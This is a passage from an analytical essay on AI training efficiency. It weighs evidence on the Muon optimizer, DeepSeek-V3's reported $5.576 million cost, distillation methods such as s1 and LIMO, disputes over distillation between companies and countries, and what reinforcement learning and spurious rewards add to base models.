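Muon needs less training text, but its extra calculations can cancel out that saving. *Dion* (2025) estimated that existing Muon software would add 278 days to a run like that of Llama 3 405B, because many chips would repeat the same work. In theory, Muon adds only 0.5% to the computation. Kimi K2 showed that a trillion-parameter run was practical, although it is a mixture of experts, whose smaller matrices take less computation to orthogonalise. *Gram Newton-Schulz* has since cut the optimizer's running time by up to half in models of that size.

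In other settings, Muon's extra computing time still matters. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per training step at every size, which is good evidence that the effect does not disappear with scale, but its steps were slower, which cancelled some or all of the time saved. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW won on small language models given equal time. That test used a basic version of Muon on one chip, where the optimizer took more than half the running time, so it is weak evidence of how Muon would perform with well-written software on thousands of chips.

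Lower loss after pretraining may also fail to produce a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models with each optimizer and then fine-tuned them (trained them further for particular tasks). With enough pretraining text, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning, and in larger models this happened at fewer tokens per parameter. Nobody has shown that the pattern continues in the largest models, but if it does, Muon could be the worse choice for a company's final product.

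The best-tuned comparisons suggest that Muon saves 10 to 30% in text, well short of half. Moonshot, Zhipu (the developer of GLM) and DeepSeek probably wouldn't keep using Muon if it made their products worse, but their use of it doesn't show how large the gain is. On a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, even a speedup of 1.1 would save $11 million to $51 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume, if the extra calculations take little compute.

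### What outsiders had that large companies lacked

Neither team had more computing power than a large company. The speedrun offers a strong shared baseline, results within minutes, and public credit. Jordan invites anyone who sets a record to "vacuum up all the clout". The speedrun also rewards people for removing parts of the model, which academic reviewers rarely do, and one record came partly from dropping an attention layer. Even so, METR reports that contestants went months without noticing that the program was ignoring one of its settings, and that an AI system called Station found the problem.

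Companies had good reason to be sceptical of new optimizers. Wen and Hall's team lists seven optimizers besides Muon whose creators claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW. A company that tested such claims would usually have found that they did not hold up, so a real improvement was easy to ignore. The speedrun made Muon more credible because rivals could check the result and had a strong incentive to beat it with a better-tuned AdamW.

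Some large developers clearly were not using a private equivalent of Muon. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba reported training major models in 2024 and 2025 with AdamW or close relatives of it, and DeepSeek switched to Muon for V4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little to tell whether they had an equivalent. The nearest known equivalent of FlashAttention was Nvidia's code, which was public.

The delays favour Yudkowsky's view. By 2020, researchers had Shampoo, GPT-2-sized models and chips that could multiply matrices quickly at low precision, yet Muon appeared only in 2024. FlashAttention was delayed about as long. Neither required a stronger language model, and both were affordable for a small group. But the gains were the size Christiano expects in a crowded field. FlashAttention's speedup was much smaller when compared with expert code, and Muon's gain in well-tuned tests is far below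 the fourfold improvement that he said would surprise him.

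## DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost and the market fall of January 2025

DeepSeek-V3 combined many savings in one large training run. DeepSeek released the model on 26 December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million, while its American rivals were raising billions. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need far fewer of its chips. The cost figure was probably accurate, but it covered much less than many people assumed.

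### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total for three stages:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

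DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens lasted about 54 days.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries. A rental price includes only a share of a chip's purchase price, but DeepSeek had its own cluster, so someone had to buy all the chips before the run could start. Post-training looks especially cheap because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the answers of an early R1 model, whose own training is not in the total. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Allen slightly overstated the omissions when he said that the figure excludes post-training altogether.

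Some of the trial runs were large. To check that 8-bit arithmetic was safe, the team trained a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so each run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At V3's cost per FLOP, this single test of one component would cost about $400,000.

### Checking the figure

By the usual rule, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per second for each chip. Epoch AI calculates that this is around 23% of the peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, assuming DeepSeek had the slower version of the H800. That percentage is ordinary, and Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. If anything, it thought the run was expensive for a model of this design. Outsiders can verify the number of parameters by downloading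 the model, but they can't verify the number of tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, is the best public comparison. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, puts Llama's final training run at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, which exchange data faster than the H800s used for V3. That is 11 times V3's total and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model was stronger overall than Llama's, especially in mathematics and programming.

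V3 needed far fewer hours than Llama because each token required less work. Llama is a dense model, meaning that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly the same amount of text as V3. The chips therefore did almost the same number of operations per hour in both runs.

### How the savings worked

Most of V3's layers contain 257 small networks, called experts. One processes every token. The model scores the other 256 for each token, runs the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model therefore uses only 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, though all of them can store what it has learned.

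Some experts tend to be chosen too often, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually discouraged this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustment that affects whether the model chooses it but not how much its output counts. After each training step, the program lowers the adjustment by 0.001 for an overloaded expert and raises it by 0.001 for an underused one. After about 20 overloaded steps, an expert that scores 0.62 for a token would lose its place to one that scores 0.60.

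Spreading experts over many chips creates another problem, because the chips must constantly send each other data. For V3, sending it took about as long as the calculations. Epoch AI estimates that delivering tokens to their experts in the forward direction alone would have taken 11 days over the slower connections, and that all such traffic could have taken longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets the chips calculate with one batch of text while the data for another is travelling.

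V3 also did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so if a program scales a whole table of values to fit its largest entry, small entries can round to zero. DeepSeek scaled the values in small groups, so that one extreme value affected only its own group. The H800 also rounds too much when it adds up long sums, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 values. In the trial runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

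The comparison with Llama suggests that these two pieces of engineering kept V3's mixture of experts running about as fast as a dense model, even though a mixture of experts is harder to spread over many chips. They don't seem to have made V3's chips much more productive than Meta's.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly saves money after training. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA compresses these into 576 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct what it needs. For a passage of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this reduces the memory needed from about 512 gigabytes to 9. MLA therefore helps to explain DeepSeek's low prices, but little of the reported $5.576 million training cost.

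| Component | Main benefit | How new it was |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Less computation per token | In the literature since at least 2017; DeepSeek's version dates from 2024 |
| Adjustments to balance experts | Even use of chips without a large penalty | DeepSeek's own, from 2024 |
| MLA | Less memory when writing | Introduced in DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 |
| 8-bit training | Faster arithmetic | Known from research; first published success in so large a model |
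| DualPipe | Less waiting for data | New, based on 2023 work on similar schedules |
| Predicting two tokens ahead | More learning from each token | Adapted from a 2024 paper |

Even the 8-bit training may have been new only to the public. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading American labs had been using it for some time.

### What the whole company spent

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, believe that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. From this they estimate that its servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They derive these numbers from their own model of chip supply, not from DeepSeek's accounts. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and financed DeepSeek, also used the chips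 for trading.

TechSpot repeated the claim that the true cost behind the $5.576 million was $1.6 billion. I think this comparison is as misleading as the one it was meant to correct, because it compares the price of several years' worth of equipment with the cost of using a small part of it for two months. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used 0.6% of that.

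A fairer estimate of V3's development cost would lie between the two numbers. If final runs used 12 to 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total compute cost would be $25 million to $45 million. Salaries would add to this. Patel and colleagues put the workforce at about 150, and Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even at the lower salary, 150 people would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the cost of the run.

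### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Two days after the market fell, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a reply titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted the reported training cost of $5.576 million but denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier.

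Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones from a year before should have cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, as if their training budget had been halved. On these estimates, a model like V3 should have cost an eighth as much as its American counterparts just by keeping up with the trend.

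By this calculation, V3 was ahead of the trend only if the American models had cost more than about $45 million. But if costs were falling threefold a year, the threshold would be $33 million, which "a few" tens of millions could exceed. Amodei also runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would have looked less useful if DeepSeek had needed very few chips. Still, Epoch AI, an outside observer, reached a similar view, guessing that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American labs in efficiency.

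People who saw a real break from the trend could cite the comparison with Llama. If costs fall fourfold a year, they should fall by less than a factor of two in five months, but DeepSeek used one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta. Patel and colleagues doubted the headline cost, but wrote that DeepSeek had made improvements that leading labs had not yet achieved, and expected Western companies to copy them almost immediately. Amodei also praised DeepSeek's handling of attention memory and its use of mixture of experts.

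Prices were weaker evidence for the same view than they seemed, because they depend on the seller's profit margin as well as its costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to OpenAI's large margins. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was earning nothing on its sales, and noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 and attracted little attention.

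These positions can be reconciled, because V3 was a large advance on the best models that companies had described in public but probably an ordinary one compared with the leading labs' unpublished work. Investors could compare V3 only with the public models.

### 27 January and the spending that followed

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% that day, the largest one-day loss of value for any company up to then. The immediate causes were DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January and the sudden popularity of the company's app. According to TechSpot, investors asked why anyone would keep spending billions on Nvidia's best chips if a start-up could build such a powerful model without them.

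The $5.576 million figure had been public for a month when the market fell. Anyone could have read the technical report in December and sold Nvidia's shares, so investors either overlooked the news or overreacted to it later. Both explanations fit Yudkowsky's claim that even heavily traded markets can respond late, and this example is much stronger than the fall over Evergrande that he used in 2021.

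Amodei called the drop "baffling". In his view, a company that learns to train a model for half the money will spend the same amount or more on a better model, because the better model is worth more than the saving. Economists call a related effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. When the cost of a given amount of AI falls to a quarter of what it was, total spending falls only if customers buy less than four times as much.

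At the end of January, Patel and colleagues already saw rental prices rising for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta grew by about two-thirds in 2025, and the companies planned another large increase for 2026. This refutes the prediction that cheap training would soon reduce demand for chips. V3 may not have caused the increase, since the companies might have spent as much without it.

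Investors also feared, more reasonably, that very low prices would turn AI models into a commodity and leave developers with little profit to spend on chips (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025, *DeepSeek Debrief*). High spending in 2025 does not rule this out, because the danger depends on competition between sellers.

### DeepSeek's models since V3

DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for 16 months. The Decoder notes that R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all used it. In April 2026 the company released previews of two new models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures needed to estimate their pretraining costs. The last column assumes the same cost per FLOP as V3:

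| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Pretraining compute | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.3 million, as reported |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $16 million |

The smaller model took about a quarter less compute than V3, yet its base version beat V3.2's on 17 of the 24 tests DeepSeek reports. It did worse on several others, including competition mathematics. V4-Pro took three times as much compute as V3, so DeepSeek used its savings partly to build a larger model, as Amodei had said companies do. These estimates leave out post-training, which has become more elaborate. DeepSeek now trains separate models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then trains a single model to imitate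 them.

Much of the new engineering makes the models cheaper to use. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much attention memory. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that the model's reasoning is three to six months behind the best models.

In summer 2026, the research firm Artificial Analysis measured what customers paid for the finished V4-Flash. Wallstreetcn's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低* reports that an average task cost about 3 cents, compared with $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The three models are not equally capable, so the 105-fold price difference between Claude Fable 5 and V4-Flash overstates the difference in efficiency. But DeepSeek no longer seems to be selling at cost. The same article cites reports that DeepSeek's sales to developers bring in $400 million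 to $500 million a year, with a gross margin above 50%.

DeepSeek's prices have started to rise. V4-Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens, while its successor, V4.1-Flash, costs $0.60 at quiet times and $1.20 at busy times, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. AsiaOne (2026) reports in *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* that the company is also raising money, hiring and adding computing capacity.

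### A missed saving at Meta

V3 does not count as a cheap idea, because small experiments could not have established most of its savings, and Patel and colleagues report that MLA alone took a team several months. Several of the components were also less than a year old. Christiano expects this kind of rapid accumulation of moderate improvements in a crowded field, and Amodei's figures suggest that the leading labs were making similar progress.

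Meta, one of the richest developers, is harder to fit into that account. It trained Llama 3.1 405B as a dense model, at a far higher cost than V3, although mixtures of experts had been public for years. Meta may have known of the idea and avoided it as too risky, which would fit Epoch AI's suggestion that companies prefer proven recipes for their largest runs. DeepSeek itself traced sudden rises in V4's loss to the expert layers and had to develop new methods to prevent them.

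## What cheap methods take from expensive models

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, January 2025) turned an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model with 26 minutes of training on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $10 to $21 at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. But they started from a model that Alibaba had spent millions of dollars to train, and trained it on solutions written by a Google model. The $10 to $21 leaves out what those two companies spent on their models. DeepSeek-V3's reported price also left out earlier spending, but that spending was on DeepSeek's own experiments.

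Many cheap methods may work by bringing out an ability that a model picked up during expensive pretraining but rarely shows. If so, these methods are weaker evidence of neglected opportunities than their low cost suggests, because they would have been useless before the expensive model existed. Researchers can test this explanation by trying the same method on weaker models and by checking whether the expensive model could already do the task some of the time.

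### Copying ChatGPT's style

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can save a great deal of compute, but only for someone who already has the original model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

In 2023, several groups tried distillation on models they didn't own. Stanford trained Alpaca to follow instructions by fine-tuning LLaMA, a Meta model that researchers could download, on the outputs of an OpenAI model. Other teams did the same with ChatGPT's outputs, and some reported that their copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT.

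Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that this impression was mostly wrong. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the copies were no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts, where ChatGPT scored 31:

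| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned to sound like it. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and raters without expertise or much time missed the errors. Training on examples similar to the test did help, but 6,000 short answers can't contain many of the facts needed for the test, so they probably taught the model to answer briefly using what it had already learned. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding more ChatGPT answers.

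LIMA, a 2023 project, showed that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could be enough to make a model answer the way users prefer. If the model already has the knowledge, it only has to learn a format and a tone from the examples.

Microsoft pretrained its small Phi models largely on text that larger models had written. Epoch AI mentions them as a sign that synthetic text can save even more compute than ordinary distillation. The small models' training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger models that wrote the text.

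### A thousand examples of reasoning

Imitation worked much better for mathematical reasoning in 2025. To train the model s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed faulty examples and questions that two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions from 50 fields, favouring those with long reasoning.

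The s1 paper also describes a way to make the finished model reason longer. When s1 generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the program replaces the marker with the word "Wait". In one example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after "Wait" and finds three.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that strong reasoning models, including R1, often failed. All the models in this table started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters:

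| Model | Examples | Source of the reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ, another Alibaba model | 43.3% | 82.4% |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| s1 with "Wait" | 1,000 | Gemini | 56.7% | 93.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | R1, other models and people | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% |
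| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

Small differences on the AIME's 30 problems mean little. Ye and colleagues measured the same starting model at 16.5%, ten points below the s1 team's figure. They advertise an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1%, but 6.5% is the score of a model that got worse after training on 100,000 uncurated examples. The fair baseline is 16.5%, and the gain from there is still very large, at about 41 points.

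The best evidence that these small datasets brought out an existing ability comes from an experiment in *LIMO*. Ye and colleagues trained an older Alibaba model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples. It had the same design and size as Qwen2.5, but its pretraining included less mathematical text, and of lower quality. Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, so the method would have seemed to fail if tried one model generation earlier.

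The s1 examples support the same conclusion. Only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the set were correct, so the model trained on them can't have learned much mathematics from them. It more likely learned to write at length and check its work. The choice of examples mattered, since training on the 1,000 chosen ones gave an AIME score of 50.0%, while 1,000 random ones gave only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is not clearly better than 50.0%, and took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

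Reinforcement learning on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models had produced similar AIME scores, from 47% to 50%, without a teacher model. Since such different methods produced similar scores, the starting model probably determines much of the score.

DeepSeek's distilled model performed well above this level, so the same base model learned far more from imitating R1 than from reinforcement learning. R1 is about 20 times as large and had found ways to solve problems that the smaller model seldom found by itself. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model could already reason after pretraining and that their examples only activated this ability. That is plausible for their 1,000 examples, but DeepSeek's smaller model seems to have learned something new from R1's 800,000.

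Imitation failed in 2023 but succeeded two years later because the base models and the teachers' outputs had both changed. Ye and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, but used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone in Llama 3. The teachers' outputs had changed from chat answers, which mostly show a conclusion, to long solutions that show each step, including the mistakes and corrections.

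### Accusations of copying on a large scale

By 2026, distillation had become a subject of dispute between companies and then between governments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said that distillation is legitimate and that leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objected to competitors distilling its models without permission.

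The accusations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, and Anthropic separately named seven Chinese laboratories (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). ClawBeat (2026) puts one operation linked to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges in *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, a summary of a report by The Hacker News.

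Alibaba did not answer a request for comment before the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article on the June accusation. The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to slow a rival country. China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

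Tian is right that the practice is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. Even accurate counts wouldn't show how much any model improved, and EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's share of Chinese progress. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to make its distilled model. If a good part of them contained useful reasoning, they could have replaced a lot of expensive research.

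### What a base model can do with many tries

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't need a teacher, so the model must either create an ability during training or already have it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem each time, then

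pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so it is more reliable on a narrower range of problems. Its average success rate rises from 26% to 45% with one try but falls from 96% to 50% with 128 tries.

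Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 tries. DAPO's model was nearly 30 points ahead of its base model with one try, but it also fell behind as the number of tries increased.

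Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program making 1,024 random guesses would find the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, gave the same result.

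By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model no matter how many tries both were given. This supports the view that a teacher model adds abilities the base model lacked, while the reinforcement learning of early 2025 mainly made models give good answers more often.

Getting good answers more often is still valuable, because a user who asks a question once gets little from a model that would be right on the hundredth try, especially if nobody can tell which answer is correct. But the finding is about where the ability comes from, and most of it was already in the model.

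### Whether longer training adds more

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. In 2025, Nvidia's ProRL project trained a small model for far longer than usual and reported that the model then solved some problems that its starting version had failed on every attempt.

Later experiments support a position in between. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each one when given up to 64 tries. Short training mostly taught the model a useful format, but longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

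*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers first trained models to solve problems by working forwards, working backwards, or using either method. Reinforcement learning then extended these skills from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine. But models taught only one method stopped improving at about 50% to 60% on the harder problems. The model taught both did better because reinforcement learning could teach it which method suited which problem. In this setting, reinforcement learning built on the methods a model had already learned but did not produce the missing one.

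### Random rewards and leaked tests

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this to an extreme by deciding rewards with the equivalent of a coin toss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reward for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
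| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Random answers | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference from Qwen to the fact that Qwen often writes code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Qwen's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with false rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

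This habit accounts for at most about half of the improvement. If the model had written a program for every problem and been as accurate as before, it would have scored 60.9%, but random rewards brought it to 70.8%.

Rewards assigned by coin toss can add up in favour of what a model already does most. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which holds back rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual limit of a 20% relative increase, a token with a probability of 90% would reach its limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising.

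Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. When they showed it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the remaining text word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards steadily improved the model, and they raised its performance above what the base version could reach with many tries.

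Part of the gain also came from how the models were measured. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt follows the official chat format, so some of the apparent learning was recovery from a bad starting prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, report starting scores that are too low.

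Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. This would suggest that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model. The review treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

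The leaked tests also cast doubt on the cheap replications of R1-Zero, most of which used Qwen models and the 2024 AIME. When given the first 60% of each problem from that contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 20% of the problems. Dr. GRPO started from this model, so memorization may have contributed to its score. DeepSeek's main result is less doubtful because R1 also did well on the 2025 AIME. In Shao and colleagues' tests on the 2025 contest, false rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

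### The full bill for a $50 model

s1 became known as a $50 model, which is generous if the price covers only the fine-tuning. A full bill also has to include the base model and the teacher. Google doesn't disclose what Gemini cost, but the s1 team later replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's for a version called s1.1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains. R1 can therefore stand in as the teacher.

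| Item | Estimated cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | $10–$21 | The s1 team |
| Comparison run on all 59,000 examples | $590–$1,180 | The s1 team |
| A teacher's answers to 59,029 questions | About $650 | The s1 team |
| Pretraining the Qwen base model | At most $8–39 million | Alibaba |
| Final training of V3 and R1 | $5.9 million | DeepSeek |
| Total | $14–45 million | |

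The third row assumes 5,000 tokens per answer at $2.19 per million, the price DeepSeek charged for R1. The base model's cost comes from the usual rule and the chip prices that Denain and Wu assume. That cost is an upper limit, because Wu and colleagues say only that Alibaba trained the Qwen family on up to 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained this model on a quarter of that, the total would be $8 million to $16 million. In either case, the fine-tuning is roughly a millionth of the total, which excludes salaries and failed experiments.

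### When earlier costs should count

Every idea would look expensive if we counted the cost of all the earlier work it depends on. Alibaba also gives the base model away. If 1,000 projects used it, each project's share of the cost would be $8,000 to $39,000 at the upper limit, and the next team to copy s1 would pay none of it.

Which costs to count depends on what the estimate is for. A team deciding whether to repeat s1 needs only the cost of repeating it. A government estimating what it would take to build such a model without foreign help must also count the cost of developing the earlier models it relies on. Those earlier models matter mainly for when they appeared if the aim is to judge whether researchers overlooked an idea. OpenAI had already paid for GPT-3 before anyone tested chain-of-thought prompting, so including GPT-3's training cost in the cost of the idea would hide that nobody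 had run a test costing a few dollars.

By that standard, nobody overlooked s1 for long. Its base model came out in September 2024. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so outsiders had little to imitate until other developers released models with visible reasoning, as Google did in December. The s1 paper followed about six weeks later. Christiano would expect a discovery this quick, and the poor result with Qwen1.5 suggests that the method could not have worked much earlier on Alibaba's models.

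OpenAI might have been able to build a reasoning model earlier, from GPT-4, since people can write long solutions without a teacher model. People wrote some of LIMO's examples. Nobody has published an experiment testing whether a thousand such solutions would have taught GPT-4 to reason at length. If they would have, OpenAI could have had a reasoning model well over a year before o1, for little more than the cost of hiring mathematicians for a few months.

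The argument about hidden costs doesn't apply to the Chinchilla correction, FlashAttention or Muon, because they changed how developers train models from scratch, which doesn't require an existing expensive model.

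## When AI companies knew of ideas they had not published

OpenAI may have had a working reasoning model long before anyone outside the company knew of it. Outsiders can usually look up only publication dates, so they may misjudge how long an idea took to find. Suppose an idea becomes usable in January 2022, a company discovers it that July, and a paper describes it in January 2024. The company found the idea in six months, as Christiano would expect, and then kept it secret for eighteen months. To outsiders, the field seems to have missed the idea for two years, as Yudkowsky would expect.

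Secrecy can also hide when an idea became usable. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months few people outside the company could have tried anything on it. If GPT-4's base model was strong enough for the R1-Zero recipe, the recipe was usable about 25 months before the o1 preview, rather than the 18 months counted from GPT-4's release.

### How to date a private discovery

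Dated internal documents are the best evidence that a company already knew of an idea, especially when a court has forced the company to hand them over, because they predate any argument about who came first. Such documents seldom cover training methods. For example, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many early emails public, but they are mostly about money and control of the company.

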